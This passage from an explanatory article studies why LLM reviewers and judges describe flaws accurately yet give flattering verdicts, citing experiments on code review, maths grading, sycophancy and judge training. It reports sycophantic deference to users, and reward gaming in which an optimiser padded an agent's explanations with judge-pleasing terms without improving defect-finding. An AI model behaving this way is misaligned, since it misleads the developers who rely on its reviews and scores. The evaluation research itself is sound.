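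The evidence scores mostly fit this account. With GPT-5.5, PRGuard blocked all 26 changes for which its review gave complete evidence and none of the other 11. With DeepSeek, three of the four unblocked changes lacked complete evidence. The graders considered the evidence for the fourth complete, so PRGuard's own check was either stricter than theirs or wrong.

The rule still leaves some room for leniency. PRGuard can also downgrade a vulnerability because the model considers it an ordinary correctness problem rather than a security one. A model that plays down flaws could do so at that point, and the rule would then produce a milder verdict. The published scores don't separate these downgrades from those made for missing evidence, so a reader would have to check why the model downgraded each flaw.

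A comparison on 19 other harmful changes also suggests that the verdict depends more on having complete evidence for a flaw than on identifying it. When GPT-5.5 saw only the changed lines, it identified 13 flaws, gave complete evidence for 6 and blocked 9 changes. With the full system, which supplied additional code, it identified 14, gave complete evidence for 12 and blocked 13. The full system also differed in other ways, so the extra evidence may not be the only cause.

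### Verdicts changed more often than diagnoses

Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard a second time on 44 harmful changes, the 37 in Pool B and 7 others. With DeepSeek, the verdict switched between blocking and not blocking in 11 cases (25.0%), but identification changed in only 3 (6.8%). With GPT-5.5, the figures were 8 (18.2%) and 2 (4.5%). PRGuard was more consistent about which flaw it described than about whether to block the change.

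In Pool B, DeepSeek's verdict differed between the original and repeat runs on 8 of the 37 code changes. It had left only four unblocked in the original run, so at least four of the eight must have gone from blocked to unblocked. In the repeat run, it therefore blocked between 25 and 33 code changes. The four flaws it named but did not block come from a single run, and another run would give a different set, perhaps a larger one.

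A fixed rule can turn small changes in a model's judgement into different verdicts. If the model's assessment of one link in the evidence is borderline, it may validate the flaw in one run and downgrade it in the next, while describing the flaw in much the same way. A design reviewer with a cut-off for approval could behave the same way.

### What carries over to design

Separate scoring transfers well to code review. A tester can record whether a review lowered the order service's score, whether it named the gateway flaw, and whether it showed that the flaw matters. The third score needs the most adaptation.

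| Score | Harmful change | Degraded order service |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The review blocks the change | The score drop is at least the one that developers set as the standard |
| Identification | It describes the missing or broken protection and what follows | It says that `OrderService` creates its own gateway instead of receiving one |
| Evidence | It points to the code that proves an attack is possible | It points to the `new CardGateway()` line and to a reason why someone will need to replace the gateway |

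For a vulnerability, all the evidence can be in the code, and Chen and colleagues ran a working attack for each of the 12 vulnerabilities PRGuard discovered. The order service's code shows that it depends on the gateway, but whether this is harmful depends on the shop's plans. Under a rule like PRGuard's, a reviewer who didn't know those plans would comment on the gateway but not block it. That would be a reasonable response to missing information rather than flattery.

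The contradiction label applies less well to design reviews. A reviewer should reject a program that fails its requirement, however small the bug, so an approval that accurately describes the bug contradicts itself. But a design can have a real weakness and still deserve approval. To label design reviews the same way, GPT-4o would have to decide how serious each weakness was, so its labels would depend on its own view of the design. The estimate that 12% of Gemini's approvals came with negative reasons therefore doesn't indicate how often a model gives a flattering verdict on a design.

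False rejections also mean something different when a model judges a design. Tests can show that a model was wrong to reject a correct program, but a model that rejects the clean order service over its handling of declined cards may be right. Measuring the drop in score would allow for such complaints, but neither experiment did this.

One remedy also fails here because there is no failing test. Jin and Chen propose running a model's suggested repair alongside the original program and overturning the rejection if both pass the tests and give the same results. This removes many false rejections when the review is for bugs. But the original order service and its repaired version would charge the same customers the same amounts, so the procedure would overturn a correct rejection of the degraded design.

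Of these findings, blocking code for the wrong reason is the most likely to recur in design review, and it may be more common there. Most classes have something a reviewer can criticise, and no test can show that a complaint about method names was irrelevant. The risk is probably greatest for flaws where something is missing, or where the evidence is in another file, as it was for CodeRabbit. The gateway flaw is visible in a line of code, so results from the order service alone could overstate a reviewer's ability.

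Planted flaws may also make reviewers look better than they are. On 42 hardware designs, the 12 models in *RTLReviewBench* together missed 28 of 504 bugs that arose when models wrote the code (5.6%), but only 9 of 504 that a program inserted (1.8%). An inserted bug changes one visible detail, whereas a natural one sits in code that was written to look right. If the same pattern holds for design flaws, models will name planted ones more often than those developers leave in by accident. It is unclear whether the verdicts would also differ, since a model may describe both kinds accurately and still weigh them differently.

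## Why an accurate critique can end in a flattering verdict, and what changes it

A model that names the gateway flaw may still give the degraded order service a 9 because it considers the flaw trivial, wrote the score before examining the code, or is going along with a user who praised the code. Its training may also not have taught it to make the critique and the verdict agree. More than one of these explanations can be true, but each predicts that a different change would lower the score, so a tester can separate them by changing one thing at a time.

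### Seeing the flaw but counting it lightly

The best-documented examples come from mathematics. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 exam answers by high-school students. The models received a reference solution with cumulative points attached to its steps, so a student earned three points, for instance, only if every step up to the three-point mark was correct.

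One student had to simplify a trigonometric function and use the result in later parts of the problem. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, when it equals sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro labeled this a "major error" but gave the answer 11 points out of 14, while the human expert gave it 2. Gemini had awarded credit for later steps that followed logically from the wrong function, but the expert judged that the first error invalidated those steps.

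In another answer, Gemini noted that the student hadn't proved a general claim about a sequence and had then added up its terms incorrectly. It deducted one point for the first error and three for the second, which left 10 out of 14. The expert gave 5. Mao and colleagues conclude that the problem in such cases lies more in the model's scoring policy than in its ability to detect errors.

The marking scheme doesn't seem especially ambiguous, since two human markers never differed by two points or more on the 50 answers they both marked. Gemini differed from the expert by at least that much on 28.7% of answers. Of 64 such disagreements, 26 were mainly about how severely to penalise an error. However, the two cases above are among four the researchers chose as illustrations, so they can't show how often a model names the key error and then over-scores the answer. *BadScientist* (2025) reports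 a similar pattern in reviews of scientific papers, where model reviewers raised integrity concerns and still gave acceptance-level scores.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a model that scored software directories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. One library contained hard-coded passwords for a live system and discarded every error without reporting it. The model gave the library a 4 and praised its error handling as defensive. The critique addressed the relevant code but described a weakness as a strength, so the critique itself was too favorable. Gemini's critique of the trigonometry answer, by contrast, was accurate, and only its score was too favorable.

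To find out whether a model undervalues the gateway flaw, the tester can make the flaw matter more without making it easier to see. One version of the prompt says the shop will keep its single payment provider, while the other lists a new provider among several plans for next year. If the critique names the flaw in both versions but the score falls only in the second, the score reflects the flaw's consequences, and the original 9 may have been a fair judgement. If the score stays at 9 in both, the flaw isn't affecting it even when the flaw clearly matters.

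The tester can also ask, in a fresh conversation, whether the gateway or a confusing method name is the more serious problem. Models can get such rankings badly wrong. Wahi describes a contract clause with both an illegal three-year initial term and a stray semicolon. An AI agent correctly flagged the term, but the model judging its work failed it for missing the semicolon.

The matching remedy is a set of severity anchors, which define points on the scale, such as the earlier "fix before adding features" for a 6. That anchor doesn't mention gateways, so it doesn't prompt the model to look for them. But developers have to agree on the anchors and check that they produce sensible scores on unfamiliar code.

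The evidence for anchors is discouraging so far. The models grading mathematics already had a detailed marking scheme, and adding two marked answers to the same problem, one good and one poor, barely helped. The share of scores off by two points or more fell from 28.7% to 26.0% for Gemini but rose from 26.3% to 27.5% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

Wahi also tried to make the code-quality scores stricter, first by tightening the definitions and later by capping the score for certain kinds of memory leak. The original prompt matched the reference score on 46.3% of 54 directories, and none of the stricter prompts did better. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of those directories. The reference scores for the other 39 came from a model tuned to the engineers' scores, so the results mostly measure agreement with another model.

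Anchors can also look better than they are if the tester checks them on the examples used to write them. One of Wahi's prompts matched 80% of the scores on the small set used for tuning but only 51.9% on the full set.

### A score written before the reasons

A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so if the requested format puts the score first, the written critique can't influence the score. The model may then choose reasons that justify the number. The order matters less for models that use hidden reasoning before they answer.

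In the last of six attempts to improve the code-quality scores, Wahi moved the explanation ahead of the score and left the rubric unchanged. Exact agreement with the references rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points. But that gain in agreement is only five directories out of 54, and the new format matched the references on just three more directories than the original prompt had. The figures also don't separate scores that were too high from scores that were too low, so they can't show that the model became less lenient.

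*RTLReviewBench* has a better-controlled test, although it concerns bugs in hardware designs. The test separates the effect of the explanation's position from that of the instruction to trace the code step by step. The table shows the combined accuracy of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 on the same 228 modules.

| | Short explanation | Step-by-step trace |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 73.5% | 72.2% |
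| Explanation first | 81.4% | 86.7% |

Tracing the code helped only when it came before the verdict. Putting the explanation first also fixed all 15 of the self-contradictory responses mentioned earlier. But these three models had gained the most from the combined change, so the averages overstate the likely benefit for others. Claude Haiku 5.5, which was already right 97.4% of the time, didn't improve.

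The new order mainly made the models less harsh. Across all 12 models, the combined change cut false rejections from 325 to 185 but raised missed bugs from 59 to 85. GPT-4.1 missed 10 bugs instead of 2, and GPT-4.1 mini missed 16 instead of 3. For a team worried about flattering verdicts, the change would make that problem worse while reducing false rejections, which may not be a problem for the team.

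The direction of the effect seems to depend on the task. In the earlier experiment on medical and scientific answers, writing the verdict first made the judges more lenient. In the mathematics study, the standard prompt asked for the score before the explanation. When Mao and colleagues required a step-by-step verification first, the share of scores off by two points or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. But the new prompt also told the model to check whether later steps followed consistently from the first error, which may have encouraged the generous marking seen in the trigonometry answer.

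The tester can use the same request twice on the order services, changing only whether the critique or the score comes first. If writing the score first causes the flattery, the score drop should be close to zero when the score comes first and larger when the critique does. The model should name the flaw about equally often in both formats. If it names the flaw more often when the critique comes first, that format has helped it find the flaw, and the larger drop doesn't show that the model is weighing the flaw differently.

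Swapping two fields costs almost nothing, so it is worth trying even on weak evidence. A step-by-step trace costs more because providers usually charge by the token, or word fragment, and GPT-4.1's median response grew from 83 to about 270 tokens. Asking the same model repeatedly is a poor alternative. When *RTLReviewBench* took a majority vote over five answers from each of three models, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because the models usually repeated their mistakes.

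### A user who vouches for the code

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a user appears to believe. Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) measured it for four code smells in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*. They asked two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate each smell in a piece of code as absent, minor, major or critical.

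The researchers first gave each model the code with a neutral request, then the same code with one of three misleading claims: that the user was completely confident the code was clean, that an analysis tool had found no problems, or that the code followed a well-known set of design principles. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that changed. The researchers also tested an evidence-guided prompt, which included the user's claim but warned that it was unverified. The table gives the range of flip rates across the three claims and the rate with the evidence-guided prompt.

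| Smell | Qwen, misleading claims | Qwen, evidence-guided | Llama, misleading claims | Llama, evidence-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob (a class that does too much) | 47–51% | 16% | 43–48% | 13% |
| Feature envy | 73% | 20% | 66–70% | 18% |
| Data class | 62–64% | 46% | 58–61% | 42% |
| Long method | 41–53% | 27% | 38–50% | 22% |

Fahad and colleagues summarise the evidence-guided rates as 12% to 26%, which leaves out data classes, where the prompt helped least.

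A changed verdict can be more accurate than the original. With the misleading claims, Qwen apparently called every feature envy sample clean, which changed 127 of its 175 verdicts. At most 42 of those samples had the smell, so at least 85 of the changes corrected a false alarm. Recall, the share of real cases a model catches, is better evidence of harm. When the prompt claimed that an analysis tool had found nothing, neither model caught any feature envy. With the evidence-guided prompt, Qwen caught 39% of cases and Llama 59%. The accuracy table has no figures for the neutral prompt, so we can't tell from it whether the guided prompt is also better than leaving the claim out.

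The misleading prompts also told the model to answer "none", so in some of the flips it may have been following an instruction rather than deferring to an opinion. The evidence-guided prompt treated the claim as unverified, had the model go through a checklist of evidence for the smell, and gave a rule for turning that evidence into a severity rating. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

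The study also doesn't show whether the models described a smell and then denied it, because the researchers classified the words in the explanations but didn't check whether the explanations identified the problem. For feature envy, when the user claimed to be confident, 99% of the classified words in Qwen's explanations were technical terms about code structure, yet Qwen missed every case, so a critique can use the language of design analysis without naming the flaw.

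For the order services, the tester should state an opinion without requesting a particular score. One version of the request could say "I think this class is well designed", another could say "I suspect this class has problems", and a third could give no opinion. The model reviews both variants with each version. If praise from the user causes the flattery, the model will still name the gateway flaw in its critique but will score the degraded variant higher after praise. If the clean variant's score rises equally, the user's opinion has only made the model more generous in general.

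The simplest remedy is to remove the user's opinions before the code reaches the model, but a developer's message can mix opinion with relevant facts. For example, deleting "This is fine because we only have one payment provider" would also remove a good reason for leniency. The evidence-guided prompt keeps the message but needs a checklist for each kind of flaw, so the review is no longer free-form.

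### Who wrote the code

Knowing who wrote the code may also influence a verdict. Moon and colleagues found that judges were generally harsher on code labelled as a beginner's work, although those judges were assessing correctness, not design. To test the effect on design, the tester can attribute both order services to a senior engineer, then to a beginner, the user or another model. The remedy is to hide the author's name, which most review pipelines could do easily.

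The actual author may matter as well as the label. In the mathematics study, Gemini's scores were off by two points or more on 12.8% of model-written solutions, compared with 28.7% of student answers to the same problems. Writing style explains little of this gap. Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 badly marked student answers in a standard textbook style, and the scores for 89% of them were still off by at least two points. The researchers suggest that people make more varied and less predictable errors than models do. If the same is true of code, a test in which a model plants all the flaws may overstate how accurate verdicts would be on flaws introduced by people.

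### Preference training as a possible cause of praise

Developers commonly train chat models by having people compare pairs of answers and teaching the model to produce the kind they prefer. If people like both specific comments and generous scores, this training could teach a model to describe flaws accurately but still rate the code too highly.

This hypothesis is plausible, but the studies discussed here don't test it. Fahad and colleagues cite earlier work that connects sycophancy with preference training, but they vary only the prompt. A general tendency to praise code also would not explain why Jin and Chen found that models frequently reject correct programs, or the similar results for hardware. Preference training might still favour praise in open-ended judgements of quality, where no test can prove the model wrong.

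A direct test needs an open model with released versions from before and after preference training. Both versions would review the same order services. If they named the gateway flaw equally often but the later version had a smaller score drop, preference training would be a likely cause. The earlier version must already follow instructions well enough to write a review and give a score, or the comparison would mostly measure that ability.

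Even a clear result would be of little immediate help to a team using a commercial model, because the team can't undo the model's training. But the team could compare models and choose the one with the most suitable score drop.

### Training that rewards only the verdict

Some models are trained as judges on examples whose correct verdicts are known. The model chooses between two answers, explains its choice, and is rewarded if the choice is correct. The explanation doesn't affect the reward, so training does not directly encourage the model to base its verdict on sound reasons.

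*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed this reward. During training, a second model compares the judge's explanation with a reference explanation and passes it if it identifies the reason that should have settled the choice. The reward is v × r, where v is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and r is 1 for an explanation that passes and 0 for one that fails. The table compares this reward with the usual one.

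| Verdict | Explanation | Verdict-only reward | R-Align reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

R-Align was designed for judges that make the right choice for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it uses bullet points. An accurate critique with a flattering verdict is the opposite case, and it gets no credit under either reward. R-Align could still help indirectly, since a model that has to get both the critique and the verdict right may learn to derive one from the other, but the published results don't test this assumption.

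Those results do show that training on verdicts alone can make a model's reasons worse. On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, verdict-only training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts that had the wrong reason from 40.0% to 46.9%. With R-Align, accuracy was 76.3% and that share was 29.2%.

Lai and colleagues then used the trained judges to train another model. It averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks with the larger R-Align judge and 59.4 with the corresponding verdict-only judge. On the coding benchmark, it scored slightly lower with the larger R-Align judge (49.4 against 50.1), but a smaller R-Align judge produced a better score than its verdict-only counterpart. So the general improvement didn't reliably extend to writing code, and nobody measured it on reviews of code design.

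Wang and colleagues likewise multiply the score for the verdict by the average precision of the reasons, described earlier. Their reward therefore gives partial credit for the reasons, but only if the verdict is right. They report accuracies of 87.1% and 82.0% on two benchmarks for judges, 3 and 7 percentage points above verdict-only training. The measured match with human reasons rose from 25% to 37%, so most of the reasons people gave were still unmatched.

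Both methods need reference explanations, which are expensive if people write them. For most of its training data, R-Align used explanations written by Gemini 3 Pro, which also graded the benchmark results. The researchers checked those grades against human annotators, but a reference written by one model may still exclude reasons that a competent person would accept.

Planted flaws reduce this effort for code design, because the tester already knows which order service in each pair is better designed and why. The tester could train two copies of a model on the same pairs, one with the verdict-only reward and one with the combined reward. New pairs from other projects would then show how often each copy names a flaw and still gives a favourable verdict. If the combined reward lowers that rate without making the model name fewer flaws, it has made the model's verdicts match its critiques more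 closely.

The training pairs also need clean variants that receive rewards, because a model can learn to say whatever the grader rewards. In one of Wahi's systems, an automated optimiser filled an agent's explanations with terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects. A design reviewer could similarly learn to recommend dependency injection for every class. It would score well on degraded order services, but clean ones would reveal the habit.

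### Computing the verdict from the findings

A team can also stop asking the model for a verdict. The model lists its findings and gives each a severity, and an ordinary program converts those labels into a score. With the four severity levels from earlier, the program might start at 10 and subtract nothing for a cosmetic flaw, 1 for a minor one, 3 for one worth fixing soon and 6 for one that should block the change.

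Suppose the model notices that neither order service handles declined cards and labels this flaw minor in both. The clean variant then scores 9, and the degraded variant's score depends on how the model labels the gateway flaw.

| Severity given to the gateway flaw | Clean variant | Degraded variant | Score drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth fixing soon | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Minor | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Cosmetic | 9 | 9 | 0 |

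The rule prevents the model from calling the flaw worth fixing soon and then ignoring it in the score. But if the model labels the flaw cosmetic, both variants get a 9, just as they did without the rule. The rule makes the verdict follow from the critique, so the mistake is now in the severity label. PRGuard's rule has the same limit, because a finding that the model downgrades no longer blocks the change. Wahi lists ranking harms wrongly as a problem that no mechanical check in the system could solve.

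Once a program computes the verdict, a high rate of agreement between critique and verdict is no longer evidence of good judgement. The tester has to compare the severity labels with developers' ratings and check the resulting score drop against the standard the developers set.

The rule also extends the earlier check of a model's score against its own severity ratings by showing which remedy would help. If the model gives the degraded variant a 9 but the rule computes a 6 from its severity labels, using the computed verdict should lower the score. If the rule also computes a 9, the team needs better severity judgements.

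A rule that subtracts points for every finding penalises thorough critiques, because six minor complaints lower the score as much as one flaw serious enough to block the change. A rule based only on the worst finding avoids this but gives the same score whether one class builds its own gateway or ten do. Developers can set the deductions by scoring some example pairs themselves, then check the rule on others.

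The severity rule in the evidence-guided prompt for code smells has a gap. It rates one or two weak signs of a smell as minor and two or more clear signs as major, but doesn't cover a single clear sign. The gateway flaw could be such a case, since its evidence is one unmistakable line. Fahad and colleagues leave the model to apply the rule, so the model can choose any severity for that case, whereas a program would need an explicit rule for it.

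A program also needs to reject incomplete reviews. In an early version of Wahi's system, an optimiser accidentally replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The model stopped returning scores, and the program silently entered a 3 for each missing one. Because 3 was close to the typical reference score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the broken prompt. If a design reviewer returned no severity labels, a program using the subtraction rule would give the code a 10 because it would have nothing to subtract.
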